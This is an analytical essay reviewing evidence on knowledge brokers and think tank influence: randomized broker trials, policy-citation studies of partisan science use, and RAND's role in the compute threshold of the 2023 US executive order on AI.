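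Penn State's popular account of the trial, *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, says that legislators in the program introduced 23% more bills that refer to research. The trial report counts offices, not bills. This is a small slip, but it shows how a finding can change on its way to a general audience.

The coders counted references to studies, statistics and peer-reviewed findings as research language, along with calls for new research. A bill that orders a study would therefore count, even if nothing in it rested on existing evidence. A bill could also cite good research and still be bad, and the trial didn't measure whether the evidence changed what a bill would do or whether the policy would work better.

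Aides put more research language into bills, but in the survey they didn't place more value on using research to make decisions directly. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the program builds trust and open discussion, which would affect how aides think about an issue before it affects particular decisions. A less flattering possibility is that some offices added citations to bills they were going to introduce anyway. The trial can't rule this out, but aides also didn't place more value on tactical use of research, which is some evidence against it.

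The program also affected the researchers. In the control group, researchers' knowledge of the lobbying rules, their belief that policy work improves their own research, and their contact with policymakers all fell. In the program group, knowledge and belief rose, and contact didn't fall significantly. So the program seems to have kept researchers involved when many of them believed science was under attack.

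The people who developed the program also ran the trial. That is common for new programs, and they reported the null results, but I would like to see another team repeat the trial. It 
compared the whole program with a supply of reading material, so we don't know whether the initial interview, the training or the meetings produced any effects.

### What the reviews found about effectiveness

Dozens of smaller studies have not yet settled the questions that the two trials left open. *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers as facilitators of knowledge* (Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 22 studies of brokers in health settings. Eight had data on whether knowledge, skills or practice changed, and only two of those eight met the reviewers' standard of rigor.

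One of the two studies was the Canadian trial, which had a null result. The other surveyed physiotherapists before and after brokers in their own clinics spent six months promoting four assessment tools. The physiotherapists reported knowing all four tools better and using three of them more, and the improvement was still there a year later. Given these mixed results, Bornbaum and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive.

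The physiotherapists' brokers worked inside the clinics, while the Canadian brokers came from outside the departments. Being an insider may help, but the tasks also differed. Getting a physiotherapist to use a new assessment tool is presumably easier than getting a government department to change its programs.

*Roles and effectiveness of knowledge brokers for translating clinical practice guidelines* (Cross, Haines and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 newer studies, 14 of them in hospitals. Programs with a broker improved how well staff followed medical guidelines in ten studies, had mixed results in two and made no significant difference in four. Of the ten studies without randomization, seven had positive results, but most of those had no control group, so they couldn't distinguish the broker's effect from other changes over the same period.

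Three of the six randomized trials had positive results, but one of these compared brokers chosen by their peers with brokers chosen by managers, so it couldn't show whether having a broker helps. In one of the other two positive trials, the odds that a patient received appropriate screening were about 20 times higher with the program (95% interval 6.8 to 59.3). In the other, the odds that patients reported receiving the recommended care were 2.3 times higher (1.94 to 2.76). The remaining three trials found no significant change in pain relief, in early starts to dialysis, or in any of 23 measures of the quality of care.

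Cross and colleagues think brokers may struggle more with changes that need many people and departments to act together. They found no clear link between what a broker did and whether the program worked. Most of the programs combined a broker with other measures, so even a large effect may be mostly due to those measures. In one study, guideline adherence rose at one site but not at another that had lost its broker. This suggests that continuity matters, but it is a single case.

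The broadest review, *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025), covers policymakers in any field. It was done for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and includes 164 studies from a January 2023 search. Only 18 compared a program with a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. Of those 18, seven measured whether policymakers used evidence, and six had a low risk of bias. Most of the programs had some positive effect on the conditions for using evidence, such as officials' skills or motivation. Most of the individual findings come from only one or two studies each, so they are a modest basis for general advice.

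Some of those findings bear directly on think tanks:

- *Briefs.* Policy briefs on agriculture and nutrition gave readers without prior views more accurate beliefs, but had little effect on readers with strong views. Receiving a brief mostly didn't lead people to report using the evidence.
- *Clearer presentation.* Workshop participants in Kenya found evidence clearer when it came with a narrative about its context, but they didn't understand the effects any more accurately.
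- *Numbers.* Showing how much results vary, setting them beside results from other programs and including cost-effectiveness may lead policymakers to update their beliefs more.
- *Training.* Three studies found that training helped policymakers use evidence, including a course in quantitative methods for junior ministers in Pakistan. All three had some risk of bias, and in Pakistan the tests were close to what the course had taught.

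Nduku and colleagues found no impact evaluation that isolated the effect of contact between researchers and policymakers. They also found no impact evaluations of efforts to get the two groups to agree on which questions matter, and none that measured a program's effects on people's lives.

### Features that experiments have tested and features that papers describe

Research on brokers' effects overlaps little with the advice given to them. In *What does the literature tell us about brokers, intermediaries and boundary spanners?*, Neal, Brutzman and Posner summarize their 2021 review of 185 conceptual and review papers on the environment, health and education. About 80% of the papers described brokers building relationships between researchers and policymakers, 76% communicating research, 57% finding common ground, 49% building skills and 37% advising on decisions.

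These percentages show what scholars write about, not what works. The outcomes that Neal and colleagues list, such as greater trust and more use of research, are ones that scholars *expect*. Since many of the papers draw on each other, a claim can become very common without anyone having tested it. Bornbaum and colleagues' list of ten broker activities, which range from running networks to drafting grant proposals, likewise only describes the job.

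MacKillop, Quarmby and Downe (2020), in *Does knowledge brokering facilitate evidence-based policy?*, are more critical. They reviewed 75 sources on brokering for policy and identified six gaps:

- *Definitions.* Authors define brokering in many ways, and eight sources don't define it at all.
- *Theory and methods.* Much of the work consists of how-to advice or of people evaluating their own organizations.
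- *Organizations.* Thirty-eight sources focus on individual brokers and only 13 on organizations.
- *Subject.* Thirty-four sources concern health and 19 the environment. Only three concern social policy.
- *Impact.* Few studies try to measure what a broker changed.
- *Politics.* Seventeen sources never use the word "politics" or any related word, and about a third don't mention politicians as policymakers.

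The three reviewers worked at Cardiff University and had funding for the Wales Centre for Public Policy, which does this kind of brokering, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. The neglect of organizations is a serious problem for anyone interested in think tanks. A person with a good manner can win an aide's trust, but a think tank also has donors, a reputation and a research agenda, and a trial that divides 36 departments between two individual brokers doesn't vary these. In a related literature, *Examining and Contextualizing Approaches to Establish Policy Support Organizations* covers 83 organizations that support health policy with research, of which 32 were inside government, 28 were in academic institutions and only 15 were independent.

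The table below sorts the main features by the kind of evidence supporting them. It includes independence because every participant in the interview study *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research* considered independent research agencies the most useful and feasible way to improve the use of evidence.

| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
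|---|---|---|
| Sending relevant research straight to the person deciding | More evidence-backed practices, but no higher rating of research use (Dobbins and colleagues) | One randomized trial |
| Asking offices what they need, then matching them with researchers | More offices introduced bills with research language (Crowley and colleagues) | One randomized trial, run by the program's developers |
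| One-on-one help from a broker | No overall effect in Canada; mixed results in hospitals (Cross and colleagues) | Several randomized trials, in conflict |
| Fitting the method to the office's research culture | Brokers helped where culture was weak, emails where it was strong (Dobbins and colleagues) | A subgroup result from one trial |
| Training officials to use research | Positive results in three studies (Nduku and colleagues) | Tentative, with a risk of bias |
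| Publishing a brief and doing nothing more | Little effect on readers with strong views (Nduku and colleagues) | One evaluation |
| Placing the broker inside the office | The physiotherapists' brokers were insiders and the Canadian ones were not (Bornbaum and colleagues) | A comparison of two unlike studies |
| Building trust and relationships | In about 80% of papers (Neal and colleagues); part of the package in Congress | Often described, never isolated in a trial |
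| Finding common ground between the two sides | In 57% of papers (Neal and colleagues) | Often described, no impact evaluation |
| Independence from interested parties | Legislators say they want it | Interviews only |

Authors often invoke salience, credibility and legitimacy, but none of these trials varied one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

### How far the results carry over to AI risk

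None of these trials concerned AI policy, so they apply to AI think tanks only by analogy. The analogy is weakest in how settled the evidence is. Dobbins and colleagues could count eleven good practices because seven sound systematic reviews supported them, and the hospital studies had official guidelines to measure against. More use of research was therefore very likely an improvement. Nobody could draw up a similar list for catastrophic AI risk that most experts would accept. A broker who doubled officials' use of AI research might improve policy or spread one side's view of an open question, and a citation count would record either result as a success.

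Suppose a state legislature lets a research team randomly assign advisers on AI to half of its offices. A year later, the offices with advisers have introduced more bills that cite studies of dangerous model capabilities. The advisers clearly had an effect, but we would still need to know whether those studies were right and whether the advisers had also shared the ones that found little danger. In child health, researchers had settled most of those questions before the trial began.

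AI decisions are also rarer. A trial needs many similar decisions, such as 108 departments planning children's programs or 405 bills on families, but a government may set a compute threshold or a chip export rule only once every few years. No one can randomize a single decision, so for the largest ones we will probably have to rely on case histories, which leave it uncertain what would have happened otherwise. Smaller steps are easier to study. Trials with legislators are clearly feasible, since Crowley's group ran one in Congress and *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a later one with state legislators. A similar trial could at least test whether matching an office with AI researchers changes the questions its staff ask or how accurately they describe the research.

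MacKillop and colleagues cite Pielke's distinction between tornado politics, where people share a goal, and abortion politics, where their values conflict. AI risk has elements of both. People agree that terrorists should not get help with a biological weapon, but they disagree sharply about how much economic growth or national advantage to give up for a small reduction in that danger. The choice of evidence can also be partisan. The Journalist's Resource reports that Democrats and Republicans cite largely different research in policy documents.

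If the result on briefs and prior views holds for AI, a think tank's papers will influence officials most while the subject is new to them, and less once parties and companies have taken positions. Organizations that started early could then have had more influence than the quality of their work explains, and later ones with better evidence could struggle to change anyone's mind. This is speculation from one experiment on agriculture and nutrition, but it suggests looking at when a broker reached an official as well as what the broker said.

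The brokers in the trials also did a different job from most AI think tanks. The congressional program started from an office's own priorities and did no lobbying, and the Canadian brokers had no policy of their own to promote. Neither trial tested the work of a think tank that chooses its own questions and recommends a rule. The results support a think tank's briefings on request, training courses and matching of staff with experts more than its published recommendations.

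Still, some practical lessons seem likely to carry over to AI, because they depend more on how busy officials are than on the subject. Sending an aide the one paper relevant to a current bill is probably better than waiting for her to find it on a website. It also makes sense to ask what an office needs before writing for it. The research culture result suggests that an AI evaluation agency full of engineers may want a short technical note, while a legislator's office with no technical staff may need someone to talk to. These methods take little enough money and effort to be worth trying on weak evidence, as long as nobody treats an official's use of a paper as proof that the paper was right.

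## Whom governments cite: evidence from policy documents

The trials of brokers followed about two hundred offices and departments that had agreed to take part. Citations in policy documents are a much larger record, covering hundreds of organizations over decades, including think tanks, which no trial has randomized. But a researcher who uses citations has no control group and has to assume that a reference means somebody used the work.

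### How citation studies work

A citation study maps who cites whom. It starts with a collection of documents, usually from Overton, a database of material written for or by policymakers, including federal rules, city reports and think tank briefs. Software extracts each document's references to scholarly papers and to other policy documents. It then matches the papers by DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, to a second database that records each paper's field and how often scientists have cited it.

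The results depend heavily on what the Overton database holds. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), think tanks are 1,244 of its 2,534 sources but contribute only 6.0% of its documents. Just 4.7% of government documents cite any scholarly work, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents. The average number of scholarly references has fallen in recent years, perhaps partly because Overton has added so many government documents. The fall is therefore not clear evidence that governments are losing interest in science.

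Coverage also varies by subject. Szomszor and Adie (2022) judged that the Overton database has enough linked documents for citation analysis in some fields. They named health, economics, social care and the environment, but not AI. Adie works for Overton.

### Where governments find science-based material

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) draws on nearly 2 million American documents that 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies published between January 1998 and September 2021. The paper classifies a document as science-based if it cites at least one scientific publication. This is a loose standard, since a forty-page report that cites a single journal article would meet it.

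Of the roughly 81,000 documents in the study that government bodies had cited, some 49,000 cited no science, and these came predominantly from other government bodies. Think tanks were the largest source of the 32,000 that cited science, and supplied close to 58% of those cited in Congress. The link to think tanks was stronger for highly cited research. Doubling a document's references to ordinary papers was associated with roughly 17% higher odds that it came from a think tank, compared with about 30% for references to papers among the most cited 1% in their field.

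Kim and colleagues conclude that governments rely on think tanks when they want scientific evidence. The pattern could also arise because think tank reports cite scholarship more often than government documents do. Suppose an agency cites 100 government documents and 50 think tank reports without considering whether they draw on science. At the rates in Overton's worldwide collection, about 5 of the government documents and 15 of the reports would contain a scholarly reference. Think tanks would then supply three quarters of the agency's science-based material.

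The documents that governments cite aren't a random sample, so this calculation only shows how the pattern could arise. Under either explanation, think tanks wrote much of the research-based material that American governments cite. They were the top source of science-based documents in 13 of 17 policy areas, but in only 8 of 22 scientific fields.

### Left, right and non-ideological

To study partisanship, Kim and colleagues classified 72 think tanks as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological. They started from a score based on the positions that organizations took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2016, with cutoffs drawn from the scores of Democratic and Republican members of Congress. They also counted members of the State Policy Network, a conservative alliance, as right-leaning, and searched mission statements for ideological keywords.

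Some of the labels are surprising. The American Enterprise Institute, which most people in Washington would call conservative, is labeled non-ideological, while the Brookings Institution is labeled left-leaning. RAND, CNAS and CSIS are also labeled non-ideological, as is Open Philanthropy, which is listed as a think tank although it is mainly a grantmaker. CSET and GovAI aren't on the list, and IAPS did not yet exist.

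These labels don't help much with identifying shared funding. They describe positions on ordinary left-right disputes, so two organizations with the same funder and the same view of catastrophic AI risk could cite each other constantly and look like neutral bodies exchanging evidence.

Kim and colleagues next asked whether congressional committees cite different think tanks depending on which party controls the chamber. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. A value of 1.51 means the odds of a committee document citing such a think tank were 51% higher under Democratic control than under Republican control. 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

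| Think tank cited | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 1.51 (1.30 to 1.75) | 1.38 (1.07 to 1.76) |
| Non-ideological | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.30) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.49) |
| Right-leaning | 0.80 (0.64 to 1.00) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |

Both chambers cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democrats. The House also cited right-leaning ones less, though this drop was barely statistically significant. The Senate showed no such drop, so the claim that committees cite their ideological allies holds fully only for the House.

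The size of the models' errors implies that only about 3 or 4 in 100 House documents cite a left-leaning think tank, so a 51% increase in the odds means one or two more documents in every hundred. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they seem to treat each of some 33,000 documents as independent evidence even though the House changed hands just three times in the period.

The middle row matters most for RAND and CNAS, because neither chamber's use of non-ideological think tanks changed significantly with the party in power. Such think tanks can apparently keep their readers in Congress after an election. That is very useful to an organization working on AI risk, since the problem will outlast any one majority.

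Committee documents in Overton include hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, so it's also unclear who is doing the citing. If a think tank researcher testifies and lists her own employer's reports, the database may record this as the committee citing that think tank. Since the majority party chooses most witnesses, part of the partisan pattern may reflect who was invited to testify rather than what the committee's staff read.

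### How think tanks cite each other

Kim and colleagues also examined about 52,000 citations between think tanks. Left-leaning think tanks cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. Right-leaning think tanks cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because there were more left-leaning think tanks to cite (72, against 49 right-leaning ones). If the average think tank on each side were equally worth citing, an author who didn't care about ideology would cite the left about one and a half times as often as the right. On that rough assumption, left-leaning think tanks favored their own side by a factor of about seven and right-leaning ones by about three, so the left still looks more insular.

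The share of left-leaning think tanks' citations that went to the left also rose steadily over the two decades. The equivalent share on the right had no clear trend, and right-leaning think tanks cited the left somewhat more than before, though still rarely. Kim and colleagues suggest that many new single-issue advocacy groups appeared on the left and formed tighter networks.

The trend could instead come from growth in the database, which covered 43 of the think tanks in 1998 and 221 in 2019. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing each organization's citations in the year it first appeared, and the trend barely changed. But the test removed only first-year citations, so it can't rule out that left-leaning think tanks had a growing number of allies to cite. A measure of segregation that adjusts for the size of each group also rose, so overall growth in polarization is more believable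 than the claim that the left caused it.

### Citing science and being cited

Think tanks that cite science more often also receive more citations from other think tanks. Kim and colleagues compared 202 think tanks, adjusting for age, revenue, location, ideology and number of documents. They estimate that a think tank where 50% of documents cite science would receive about 8% more citations than a similar one where 40% do (95% interval: 1% to 15%). Twice the revenue was associated with about 14% more citations. Higher revenue may bring attention, for instance by paying for better staff, or it may result from attention, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

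They also used eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to citations from organizations that are themselves well cited. Science use predicted this measure too, but the estimate fell by more than half when they left out eight think tanks with an outsized effect on it.

The link is weakest in the areas closest to AI risk. Think tanks that cited more computing research were not significantly more central in the network, and if anything they received fewer citations. Citing science also did not clearly help in the policy area that Overton calls "conflicts, war and peace", where non-ideological think tanks had an advantage regardless of whether they cited science. Much of what RAND, CNAS and CSET write about AI concerns national security, where a think tank's reputation or access may matter more than its references. These subgroup results are imprecise, and Kim and colleagues ran dozens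 of such analyses, so some will be flukes.

Citations between think tanks were also less ideologically segregated when both the citing and the cited document used science. The odds that the two think tanks shared an ideology were about 22% lower, after adjusting for the think tank, year, policy area and scientific field. The difference came mainly from left and right both citing more work from non-ideological organizations, rather than from citing each other. Kim and colleagues name RAND as one of the main bridges. This is the best evidence here that a technical, nonpartisan think tank can reach people who distrust each other's sources. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, with scientists writing more about topics that were already less partisan.

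### Whether the parties use the same science

Officials who get their evidence through partisan channels may also see different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) compared the papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and in 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. It excluded centrist and non-ideological organizations, which presumably include RAND and CNAS.

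Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as documents from Republican-controlled ones, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. Because committees cover different subjects, it is more convincing to compare the same committee before and after a change of party. After a switch from Republican to Democratic control, a committee cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two-year Congress.

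The parties also cite the same papers less often than they would if party made no difference. Both parties had cited 31.1% of the papers with at least two citations in committee documents. When Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping each party's total and each paper's total fixed, the share rose to 58.7%. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

Different agendas explain some of this, but the gap remained when the researchers paired documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute both wrote about the minimum wage. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how the effects of a higher wage are distributed across the population, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost exclusively papers on employment and labor supply. Of the 62 papers cited across the two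 documents, only one appeared in both. Each document could describe its papers accurately and still leave out much of the relevant evidence.

The same could happen with AI. A think tank worried about the theft of model weights might cite research on hacking and espionage, while another worried about American competitiveness might cite research on investment and the cost of compliance. An official who read only one think tank's report would have no reason to suspect that it left out relevant research.

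Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 political professionals, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Of the Democrats, 96.0% trusted scientists at least partially to create unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of the Republicans. The gap was wider for complete trust, at 44.1% and 9.9%. Only 22.8% of Republicans rated the National Academies, which advise the government on science, as very trustworthy, compared with 61.2% of Democrats. A broker who relies on the authority of a scientific institution will therefore probably get further with one party than the other. (The paper's own funders include Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, both progressive groups, so a skeptical Republican might discount it for the same reason that people discount think tanks.)

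The difference in trust may help explain the difference in citations, but the survey can't show that it does. Furnas and colleagues also tested whether Republicans rely more on witnesses who are not researchers, or use more hearings for political display, and found little support for either idea. The citation gap may also arise because scientists, who mostly vote Democratic, study questions that Democrats find more useful.

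A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that computer science papers drew citations from both parties at only 20–25% of the rate expected by chance, compared with about half for papers in economics and energy. The data on Congress end with the 2019–2020 session, and computer science covers far more than AI, so this doesn't show that research on AI risk is partisan. But brokers had little computing research cited by both parties to build on.

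Papers that both parties cite also tend to be older and are less often preprints (papers posted online before peer review). AI research, by contrast, tends to be newer and is more often posted as preprints. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford, counted 34,736 AI papers on one preprint site in 2020, up from 5,478 in 2015. By the time a paper on a dangerous capability is old and well established, the models it tested will probably be out of use.

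### What citations miss

Suppose a legislator's office has already decided to make AI developers report their safety tests. The aide writing the supporting memo looks for a study that agrees and cites one from a think tank. A month earlier, another think tank had spent half an hour with her and persuaded her to exempt small developers, but the memo doesn't mention the meeting. A citation study would credit only the cited think tank with influence.

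Kim and colleagues accept that influence can also come through private briefings, lobbying, the media, social networks and people who change jobs, so they interpret their results only as a measure of prominence within the network of documents. This seriously limits what citation counts can show about AI think tanks, several of which put much of their effort into briefings, fellowships and placing staff in government. A low count could mean that officials ignore a think tank's work or that they consult its staff directly.

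Citations also don't show how much research influenced a decision compared with other factors. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, people involved in the state's health policy said that political calculation often outweighed research, especially on controversial issues. One recalled that after budget cuts reduced the legislature's own research staff, the remaining subject experts were lobbyists. Policy documents rarely cite lobbyists' advice, and some of the references they do include may be critical. The citation studies don't identify critical references because they count who cited a document, not what they wrote about it.

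The matching can also miss AI research because it relies on DOIs, which company safety reports, blog posts and many technical memos don't have. A government paper could draw on a dozen tests of dangerous capabilities and still count as citing no science. Kim and colleagues matched 94.3% of the DOIs they found, but that figure doesn't cover references without one.

The largest limitation is that the data in Kim and colleagues' study end on September 13, 2021. Congress was already discussing AI by then, and according to the AI Index, mentions of it in the congressional record more than tripled between the 2017–2018 session and the next. But that count covers every aspect of AI, from jobs to facial recognition. Catastrophic risk became a prominent subject in Washington only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. These citation records therefore cannot show whether RAND, CSET or CNAS influenced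 the main decisions on AI risk. Drafts and testimony provide better evidence about those decisions, such as the record of RAND's part in the compute threshold of the 2023 executive order on AI.

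## RAND, the compute threshold and the 2023 executive order on AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4, on safety and security, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on any AI model they trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Six weeks before the signing, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had proposed the same figure in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. RAND, reporters and a hostile senator have all commented on the drafting of the order.

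### What the threshold measures

Engineers usually count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and for most language models they can estimate it from two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the ones in use.

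Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This model is well above that threshold but only about a third of the way to the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the order's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

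Officials had good practical reasons to like this measure. A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether it will have to report, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. Training on this scale is also so expensive that the threshold leaves out nearly every company and university.

The alternative was to regulate by capability, as the order did in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Fellows at CNAS (2023) explained it to a policy audience three days after the signing. But a company can't easily apply the definition to a model it hasn't finished. Biden therefore told the Commerce secretary to write technical conditions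 for reporting. Until those were ready, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Training compute is a boundary object in Star and Griesemer's sense. An engineer uses it to budget for a training run and predict how well the model will perform. An official can use it to decide which companies must report, and an intelligence analyst can use it to estimate how many chips a foreign developer needs. The three have to agree on how to count operations, but not on how dangerous AI is.

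### Objections to the threshold

The main objection to a compute threshold is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Developers can make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a large one, or let a model do more computation each time it answers a question, which training compute does not count.

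Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a developer could then build a model with that ability without having to report it. Biden's drafters seem to have accepted a version of this objection for biology, since the lower threshold there makes sense only if a specialized model can be dangerous with relatively little compute.

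RAND's Lennart Heim defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler, but only as a first filter. They thought compute could identify models that need a closer look but should not by itself determine what developers must do about them. That seems right, and it is roughly how the order used its threshold, since crossing it triggered only reporting requirements. But a filter still needs regular adjustment, and it can't catch a dangerous model trained with little compute.

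### Alstott's testimony

In March 2023, before RAND proposed a compute threshold, its president, Jason Matheny, suggested to Congress that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

On September 19, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) recommended six actions, including making developers protect their most advanced models from theft. Alstott suggested applying this requirement to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before." In his spoken statement, he kept the comparison with existing systems but left out the figure.

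The hearing also shows why a government might want outsiders to help with drafting. Senator Mitt Romney told the witnesses that he understood "about half" of their recommendations, then said that might be an overstatement (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He thought it unrealistic to expect senators to work out the stages of AI development and draft a bill around them. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had recently left the Defense Department, said the government had a dramatic shortage of AI talent. Alstott had AI expertise and had worked in the White House, at its Office of Science and Technology Policy and on the National Security Council.

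By Pielke's test, the testimony was open advocacy. Alstott listed actions without alternatives or cost estimates, and said that oversight would not harm American innovation. According to a footnote, RAND puts its research publications through a demanding quality review, and testimony "is not a research publication." RAND thus distinguishes the testimony, the document that most resembles the order, from its reviewed research.

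The distinction mattered for at least one claim, Alstott's written statement that existing AI models could already help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, asked him about this, he said there was a risk but that RAND was still working out its size. RAND was running an experiment that compared teams planning an attack with and without AI, and he couldn't comment on interim results. RAND published the findings in January 2024, after Biden had signed the order. The plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more viable than those from teams with only the internet. Alstott's written claim was stronger than the evidence RAND had, though the findings don't show that later models are harmless.

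Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, testified alongside Alstott and disagreed with him on this point. He said that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was already extremely low and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott later replied that information had been the last barrier. Both witnesses favored DNA screening, but they viewed the threat differently even though RAND and CSET both had money from Open Philanthropy.

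### RAND's part in the drafting

The drafting became a public controversy in December 2023, when Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. A few days later, VentureBeat summarized his article, describing RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements for AI companies and noting RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy. VentureBeat also called Matheny and Alstott "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND in 2022.

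Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited more details from Politico's account in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that Alstott and other RAND staff provided "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. He added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

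RAND defended the work as normal. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, replied that RAND exists to do research and share it and its expertise with policymakers. Sella Nevo, who then ran a small RAND center on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone." He said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it that didn't concern security. A RAND spokesperson has since denied that Matheny had a role in writing the order.

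These replies dispute only how much RAND helped. The extent matters because an official who receives "initial recommendations" still has to decide who must report, what and when. With a full draft, the think tank has already made those decisions, and a busy official may change only the ones she notices.

### The six recommendations and section 4

Cruz also claims that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. The table compares them.

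| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report and secure computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them | Companies report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Commerce proposes rules to make cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers and to have foreign resellers verify identities. It sets no security standard for clusters | Partial |
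| Require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to protect them from theft | Developers above the same line report who holds the model weights and how they protect them. It sets no minimum level of security | Partial, with the same number |
| Require independent assessments before and during training and before release, and allow unsafe models to be held back | Developers report the results of their own safety tests. It provides for no independent assessor and no power to hold back a model | Weak |
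| Create a safe harbor in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent. The nearest provision is an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure | None |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and devices to know their customers | A framework encourages providers to screen customers, and agencies that fund life-science research make its use a condition of funding | Partial |
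| Require pathogen screening of synthesized genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers the screening of sequences, with no length specified | Partial |

Cruz is therefore right about five of the six subjects and wrong about the safe harbor. He also overlooks how much weaker the order was than what Alstott proposed in his testimony. Alstott wanted developers to meet security requirements and pass an outside assessment, while the order mostly required them to report information. The law may explain part of the difference, since a president has only the powers that the Constitution and Congress give him. The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about securing supplies for national defense.

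The numbers match less well than the subjects. Alstott gave three figures in the six recommendations, and only 10²⁶ appears in the order. The 50 base pairs are missing, and the cluster line is in a different place. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them would manage about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's line. (The gap is smaller if one counts faster, less precise arithmetic.)

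The order's two thresholds are more consistent with each other. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations a second, the cluster threshold, would reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of its maximum speed, it would take about a month. Whoever set the cluster threshold may have derived it from the training threshold instead of from Alstott's 10,000 chips.

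Section 4 also covers much that Alstott didn't recommend, including a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download and work on labels for AI-generated images and text. Cruz calls the section a plan to control speech, but it gives agencies no power to approve or remove what private citizens say. It does direct them to develop ways to label synthetic content and to prevent AI from generating child sexual abuse material.

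### The personal ties in the Cruz letter

Cruz argues in his letter that RAND helped write rules to benefit established AI companies to which it had personal and financial ties. His best-known example is Matheny, whom he describes as one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Matheny had stepped down in December 2023, about nine months before the letter, to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Cruz's source was Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published when Matheny was still a trustee.

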